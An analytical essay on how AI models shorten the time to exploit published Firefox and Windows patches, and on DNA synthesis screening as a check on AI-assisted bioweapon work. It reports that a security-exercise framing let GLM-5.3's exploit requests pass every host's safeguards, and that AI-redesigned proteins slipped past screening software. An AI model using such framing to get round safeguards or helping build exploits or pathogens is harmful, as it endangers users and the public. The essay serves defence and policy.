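The patch gap is the time between when a repair is published and when users install it. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a repair before the version containing it comes out. As a precaution, Mozilla restricts access to reports of fixed security bugs until most users have the update, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, adds that Mozilla describes the code changes as ordinary improvements. But an attacker can still work out what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new.

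Exploiting a known software flaw used to take experts a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Most Firefox users would have had the repair by then.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much faster AI models are. They used 18 security repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages. Each model got the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the repair, but no internet access. It first had to crash the old copy without crashing the repaired one, to show that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine normally can't access.

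Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the repairs and working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits. Half of the repairs had been public for at least 19 days before Mozilla shipped them, and the flaw behind the first exploit would have stayed open for another 18 days.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers told the models which changes were security repairs, whereas an attacker has to pick them out from all the other changes. They also tested the engine by itself, without the sandbox that protects a user's files. The test was retrospective, using repairs Mozilla had already shipped.

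Keeping source code secret may not help much. In the same study, Mythos Preview worked from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated one of the flaws they used as unlikely to be exploited.

### The same attack with a downloadable model

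In October, Epoch AI's researchers repeated the exercise with GLM-5.3 under more realistic conditions. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks on the complete browser. For each version of Firefox, the model had only what was public on its release day. The researchers told the model to look for repairs that had not yet shipped, but it had to find them and decide how to attack. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

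GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. It cost about $1,000 per version. The requests triggered no safeguards at any host, including Z.ai. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do.

The $1,000 excludes most of the research cost. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. An attacker would also have to pay for some of this preparation, but only once, and could share the result.

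The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 found it by itself in every attempt, according to Cornelißen. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

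A working exploit is also only one part of a crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

Mozilla used its 143-day head start well, repairing hundreds of old flaws in the first weeks. Nobody can use those flaws against an up-to-date browser. But GLM-5.3 used repairs that Mozilla published later to attack the browser, and each new repair gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, which they can use until users install the repair. A head start helps maintainers clear old flaws, but they also need a faster way to deliver repairs for as long as they keep finding new ones.

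### What faster releases change

For a single flaw, the time in which an attacker can use a published repair is roughly

exposure = delay to release + delay to installation − time to build an exploit.

A negative result means users have the repair before the exploit exists. The table uses the 19-day median from Anthropic's study, a month for a human expert, and Epoch AI's two-day limit for GLM-5.3. The installation delays of three and 90 days are assumptions.

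| Situation | Delay to release | Delay to installation | Time to build exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, old release schedule | 19 days | 3 days | 30 days | None |
| GLM-5.3, old release schedule | 19 days | 3 days | 2 days | 20 days |
| GLM-5.3, weekly releases | 7 days | 3 days | 2 days | 8 days |
| GLM-5.3, repair kept private until release | 0 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
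| GLM-5.3, hospital device, repair kept private until release | 0 days | 90 days | 2 days | 88 days |

Mozilla has moved from the second row towards the third. Until May, it shipped a major version every four weeks with one scheduled update in between, and finished repairs could wait for weeks. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced a weekly slot for updates, which Mozilla can skip. In September, Mozilla began releasing major versions every two weeks.

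The change cuts exposure by more than half in this example but does not eliminate it. The six versions that Epoch AI attacked were current for a total of 40 days. An attacker who started on the day each version came out and needed the full 48 hours every time would have had a working attack for 28 of those days. Even people who updated immediately would have been exposed for most of that period, because other repairs were already public when each new version arrived.

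Faster releases also mean more work for the volunteers who answer support questions. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) reports that these questions typically rise by 30% in the first ten days after a release, and warns that the volunteers could burn out now that they have fewer quiet weeks.

In the table, keeping a repair private until release helps more than weekly updates do, and Ament and colleagues recommend it where possible. They also advise maintainers not to publish repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws. But secrecy is hard in a project that works in the open. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose own AI agents found a flaw before the public repair was available, given only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. For such a project, even a careless remark in a public chat could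 give attackers enough to start looking for a flaw before its repair is released.

### Why a hospital cannot update like a browser

Firefox downloads updates in the background, and users only have to restart it. Most other software reaches its users more slowly. Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly fast updating in organisations. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a customer's computers, and does not force a restart until day 11. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. A computer that waited for the forced restart could therefore be exposed for more than ten days.

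Hospitals and factories often take longer still. Their staff may have to test an update before installing it, because a crash could stop a treatment or a production line, and many updates require downtime. Staff can update some machines only during scheduled maintenance, and some medical devices run software that only the manufacturer can change. In the last row of the table, faster releases would make no difference, because the whole delay comes after release. Cutting the installation delay from 90 days to 30 would reduce exposure from 88 days to 28.

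Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI is especially concerned about routers and phones because their updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

Software that nobody maintains never gets repaired, so its owner can only replace it, disconnect it from the internet or put other protection around it. The programmer jyn gives the example of a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012, which gains nothing from a repair to a modern system. jyn wants more critical equipment cut off from networks and updated only by someone physically present. That would stop attackers from reaching the equipment remotely or hijacking its updates, but it would make every repair slower to install. It is also less suited to machines that have to stay online.

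### Can defenders run out of bugs?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work looking for it, while maintainers lacked the resources to search all their code that carefully. If AI greatly reduces the work of searching, maintainers can find the same flaws first. Firefox was designed in separate parts so that people could understand it, and Mozilla has seen no AI discovery that an excellent human researcher could not have made. It concludes that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can eventually find them all.

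A finite number of bugs can still be replenished. If new code adds a steady number of security bugs and maintainers repair a steady share of the remaining ones each month, the total settles at

remaining bugs = new bugs per month / share repaired per month.

Suppose new code adds 20 bugs a month. If maintainers repair a tenth of the remaining bugs each month, the total settles at 200. If AI lets them repair half, it settles at 40, but if AI-written code also doubled new bugs, it would settle at 80. Mozilla acknowledges a related danger, that AI could make programs too complex for people to understand. It plans to have models check each change as it enters the code, which would reduce new bugs.

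Mozilla wrote in May that it had not reached the last of Firefox's hidden bugs. In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This is fewer than the 271 found in April, but a different model searched under different conditions, so the drop does not prove that bugs are running out. A better test would run the same search on each new version and check whether it finds fewer.

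Besides fixing individual bugs, Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to block a whole class of sandbox escapes, and its records show that Mythos Preview tried that route many times and failed. Xiao and colleagues also recommend languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors. Mozilla uses Rust but cannot halt other work to rewrite decades of older code.

Experience outside Firefox is harder to judge. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and reports that emergency response teams are under strain. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws,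 so it does not measure harm. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Mozilla's optimism is most convincing for software like Firefox, which has a large paid team and updates itself. Its maintainers can make attacks rarer and more expensive even if they never find every bug. That optimism is much less convincing for a hospital or a small open-source project, where making bugs easier to find may only add to a list of flaws that nobody has time to fix.

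### Who can shorten the gap

The people who control the two delays share the leverage here. Mozilla decides when to publish a repair and when to ship it. Whoever runs the update system decides how quickly the repair reaches users, and in a hospital that may be the device's manufacturer as well as the hospital's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI can help by giving maintainers early access and sending reports with tests and proposed repairs, but they cannot install anything on a hospital's machines.

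Many of these people need money and time more than information, so governments and companies that pay for maintenance also have a good deal of influence. jyn argues that AI has made flaws easy to find but not to fix, and wants governments to set deadlines for repairs and pay for the work, especially in hospitals and local government. A deadline alone could push a hospital to install updates without testing them. With funding, the hospital could hire staff to test updates quickly and keep spare equipment running during the tests.

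## DNA synthesis screening: a physical step that AI does not remove

Mozilla can repair a flaw in Firefox and send the repair to users within days. Nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly, so prevention matters more in biology than in software. Defenders also have an advantage in biology, because making a pathogen takes biological material, equipment and weeks of laboratory work, while a hacker can do everything on a computer. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply some of that material, whichever AI model the customer has used.

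### How a DNA company checks an order

DNA carries biological instructions as a sequence of four chemical units called nucleotides. A researcher can send a sequence to a company online and receive the matching DNA by post. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, showing that this technology could be used to make a dangerous virus. Private organisations wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s for DNA companies to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

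Companies that screen orders first use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA, as a vaccine laboratory might. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University (2025) also recommends that companies report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their own computers.

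In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical DNA. DNA companies are also well placed to judge a customer's intent, because they have a delivery address and can ask which laboratory will do the work. An AI company often knows little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card.

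### Do language models help novices in the laboratory?

If AI makes the laboratory work easier, more people will be able to misuse DNA, and screening will have to stop more of them. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

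Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts had forecast success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

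Other results favoured the models. About 69% of the people who had them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

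The trial supplied the DNA and other materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so it measured only part of what an attacker would have to do. A real attacker would also have to get past a DNA company's checks.

Models helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without them. A common explanation for the difference between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn only by doing the work.

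Bad advice was also to blame, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the trial's records by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right pieces. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with a suitable method, and 12 of those completed the task. So 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

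Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory.

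SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's newest model highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more so than earlier models. Only another laboratory trial can show how much today's models help. Judging by how far downloadable models usually lag behind the frontier, the best of them are now generally more capable than the models the participants used, so the 2025 result is weak reassurance about them too.

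### A fault that software suppliers could fix

Screening software detects dangerous sequences mainly by their resemblance to known ones. AI design tools can propose proteins that look different from a known toxin but might work the same way. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and partner organisations tested whether screening software would detect such designs, and found that thousands of the redesigned proteins got through.

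The team treated this as a security flaw and worked with the software's suppliers on an update. According to GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. All the designs were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked.

The repair shows how much leverage a few suppliers of screening software have. One update protected every DNA company that installed it, whichever AI model had produced the design. A model developer could have restricted only its own tool, and users could have switched to another. Protein design is also no longer confined to specialist biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's general-purpose models bound to five targets.

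In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated tools on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected even short fragments, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz still considers new approaches to screening urgent. One expert told the Science Media Centre that a significant challenge will be predicting which proteins that do not yet exist would be dangerous.

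*Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a tool Google DeepMind has developed that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins so that DNA companies can recognise them. This could help companies handle honest customers' orders, but the absence of a mark would prove little, because many models will not add one.

### Gaps in the checks

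DNA screening works only if suppliers do it, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes most of it as voluntary and unevenly applied. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on this problem, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are careless. Otherwise attackers would go straight to those suppliers, and high average coverage would help little.

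Even careful companies can miss an order that a customer has divided among several of them, because each sees only part of it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raises this concern in a news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Companies would have to compare orders to notice a divided one, but customers do not want competitors to learn about their research. A shared system would therefore need to find suspicious combinations without revealing everyone's orders.

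Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer does not need to order it from a supplier. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that manufacturers can still check who buys a machine. They can also build machines that will not run any job a screening service has not approved. Older machines remain a problem. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

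Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Screening synthetic DNA therefore covers one important route to a dangerous pathogen, and other suppliers of biological material need their own checks.

### What the law requires

The White House published a screening framework on 29 April 2024. It required laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office. In May 2025, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports.

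The new policy is stricter. Suppliers must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers and, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test screening services and suppliers instead of relying on their assurances.

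The policy still covers only buyers with federal funding. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that companies that screen have had to compete with those that don't. A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would cover every provider that sells to American customers, according to Franz (2026) in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would support a system for detecting split orders while protecting customers' privacy.

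| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Buyers with federal research money | Buyers with federal research money | All providers selling to American customers |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mainly the supplier | NIST | Assessors, with audits |
| Main penalty | Tied to federal funding | Up to five years without federal funding | Fines of up to $750,000 |
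| Status in December 2026 | Replaced | Full force in October 2027 | Not passed |

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January (U.S. Congress, 2026). The House of Representatives has a similar bill. Both will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine them into one law.

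The bill's aim has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have an interest in such a law, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. The law would put most of the work on companies other than AI developers, and it would stop careless DNA suppliers from undercutting careful ones.

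Even the new federal policy may be hard to carry out. 王 quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. A future president could also revise the policy more easily than a law.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening a legal duty in the EU. In guidance published in October 2024, the British government asked suppliers to check orders and customers but did not legally require it. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories. The Senate bill would strengthen that incentive, but suppliers with no American customers would still lack it.

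### Screening compared with removing knowledge from models

Developers can also leave knowledge about pathogens out of a model, as in the Deep Ignorance experiment. The two measures fail in different ways:

| | Removing knowledge from a model | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One model and its copies | Orders at participating suppliers, whichever model the customer used |
| How to correct a mistake | Publish a new model, while the old one stays available | Update the software before the next order |
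| Effect of one careless company | Everyone can download its model | Its customers avoid the check until the company changes |
| Routes that avoid synthetic DNA | Also gives less help with these | No effect |
| Cost to honest researchers | A less useful model | Paperwork and delays |

Screening is the better measure once models with the dangerous knowledge are public, because regulators can inspect or fine a careless DNA supplier but cannot recall a public model. Removing the knowledge from a model is still useful because it can stop people at the planning stage, including those who would never order DNA. It works best before anyone publishes an equally capable model that has the knowledge.

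A simple calculation shows how much extra screening would offset the help an attacker gets from AI. Suppose AI multiplies the chance of completing the laboratory work by *u*, and every attacker has to order DNA. To bring the overall chance back to its earlier level, screening must stop an additional share of the dangerous orders that now get through:

additional share stopped = 1 − 1/*u*.

| How much AI multiplies the chance of success | Additional share screening must stop |
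|---|---|
| 1.4 times (central estimate from the 2025 trial) | 29% |
| 2.6 times (upper end of its range) | 62% |
| 10 times (hypothetical) | 90% |

Better screening could plausibly offset the help that models gave in 2025. Offsetting a tenfold increase would require closing nearly every gap in screening, and if AI also persuaded more people to try, screening would have to stop an even larger share. The formula does not count attackers who obtain their material in other ways.

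### Does the physical step make open biological models tolerable?

Open biological models can help researchers develop medicines and vaccines, including in laboratories that cannot afford a closed service. Supporters of these models can make the case for resilience in biology, the field where critics of resilience are most worried. They can argue that a model supplies only information, while an attacker also needs materials and skill. The trial supports this argument, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the three main tasks, although they all had the materials and half had models without safety filters. If DNA companies also refuse dangerous orders, an open model may add little risk.

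However, the trial tested novices. Good advice might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist already has much of the practical skill the participants lacked. Esvelt is particularly concerned about lone attackers with professional training, and hopes the new American policy will lead suppliers to screen all their customers.

The American policy also will not take full effect until October 2027, ten months from now. That is longer than recent estimates of the capability lag, so a biological capability that appears in a closed model today could be downloadable before the policy fully applies. Even then, the policy would still not cover private buyers.

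A published model stays available, but screening could become less effective as technology changes. Monrad and colleagues, who have advocated screening, write that checks on long orders are already insufficient alone and accept that they may one day have to give screening a lower priority. Someone who publishes a dangerous model because screening works today is relying on screening to keep working for as long as people have copies of the model.

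The physical step therefore makes some open models tolerable, such as those that explain ordinary biology or design useful proteins, because they add little to what people can already get and their benefits may be large. While much screening remains voluntary, it does not do the same for a model that makes a novice several times more likely to succeed. The developer could keep such a model on a monitored service until suppliers in the main markets have to screen every customer, and then test again whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

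### Laboratories for hire and laboratories run by AI

The argument also assumes that attackers have to do the laboratory work themselves. Contract laboratories do experiments for paying customers, and automated ones use machines for much of the work. Either could supply the practical skill that most participants in the trial lacked.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan experiments from written requests and operate the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and helped when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, without cells or animals, so they do not show that a novice could use such a laboratory to make a pathogen.

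Testers are also measuring how much laboratory work a model could direct. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra using a simulated laboratory and harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out spills, faulty equipment and contaminated samples, so success in one is weaker evidence than success in a real laboratory.

Hiring a laboratory would remove one obstacle for an attacker but could add another check. A contract laboratory knows who its customer is and what work the customer wants, so it can ask questions, refuse or call the police. It can also see the whole project, while a DNA supplier sees only one order. An automated laboratory that takes requests online could do the same if its owner has a person, rather than the agents that run the experiments, review and decide on unusual requests. An attacker who owned an automated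 laboratory would avoid these checks but would still need a lot of money, equipment and supplies.

Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract and automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens and other biological material. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to pass warnings to the police. If a DNA company refuses a suspicious order without telling anyone, the customer can try elsewhere. If the company reports the order, investigators might be able to connect it with a strange request to a contract laboratory.

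Some attacks could still get past every check. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also save lives in a natural epidemic.
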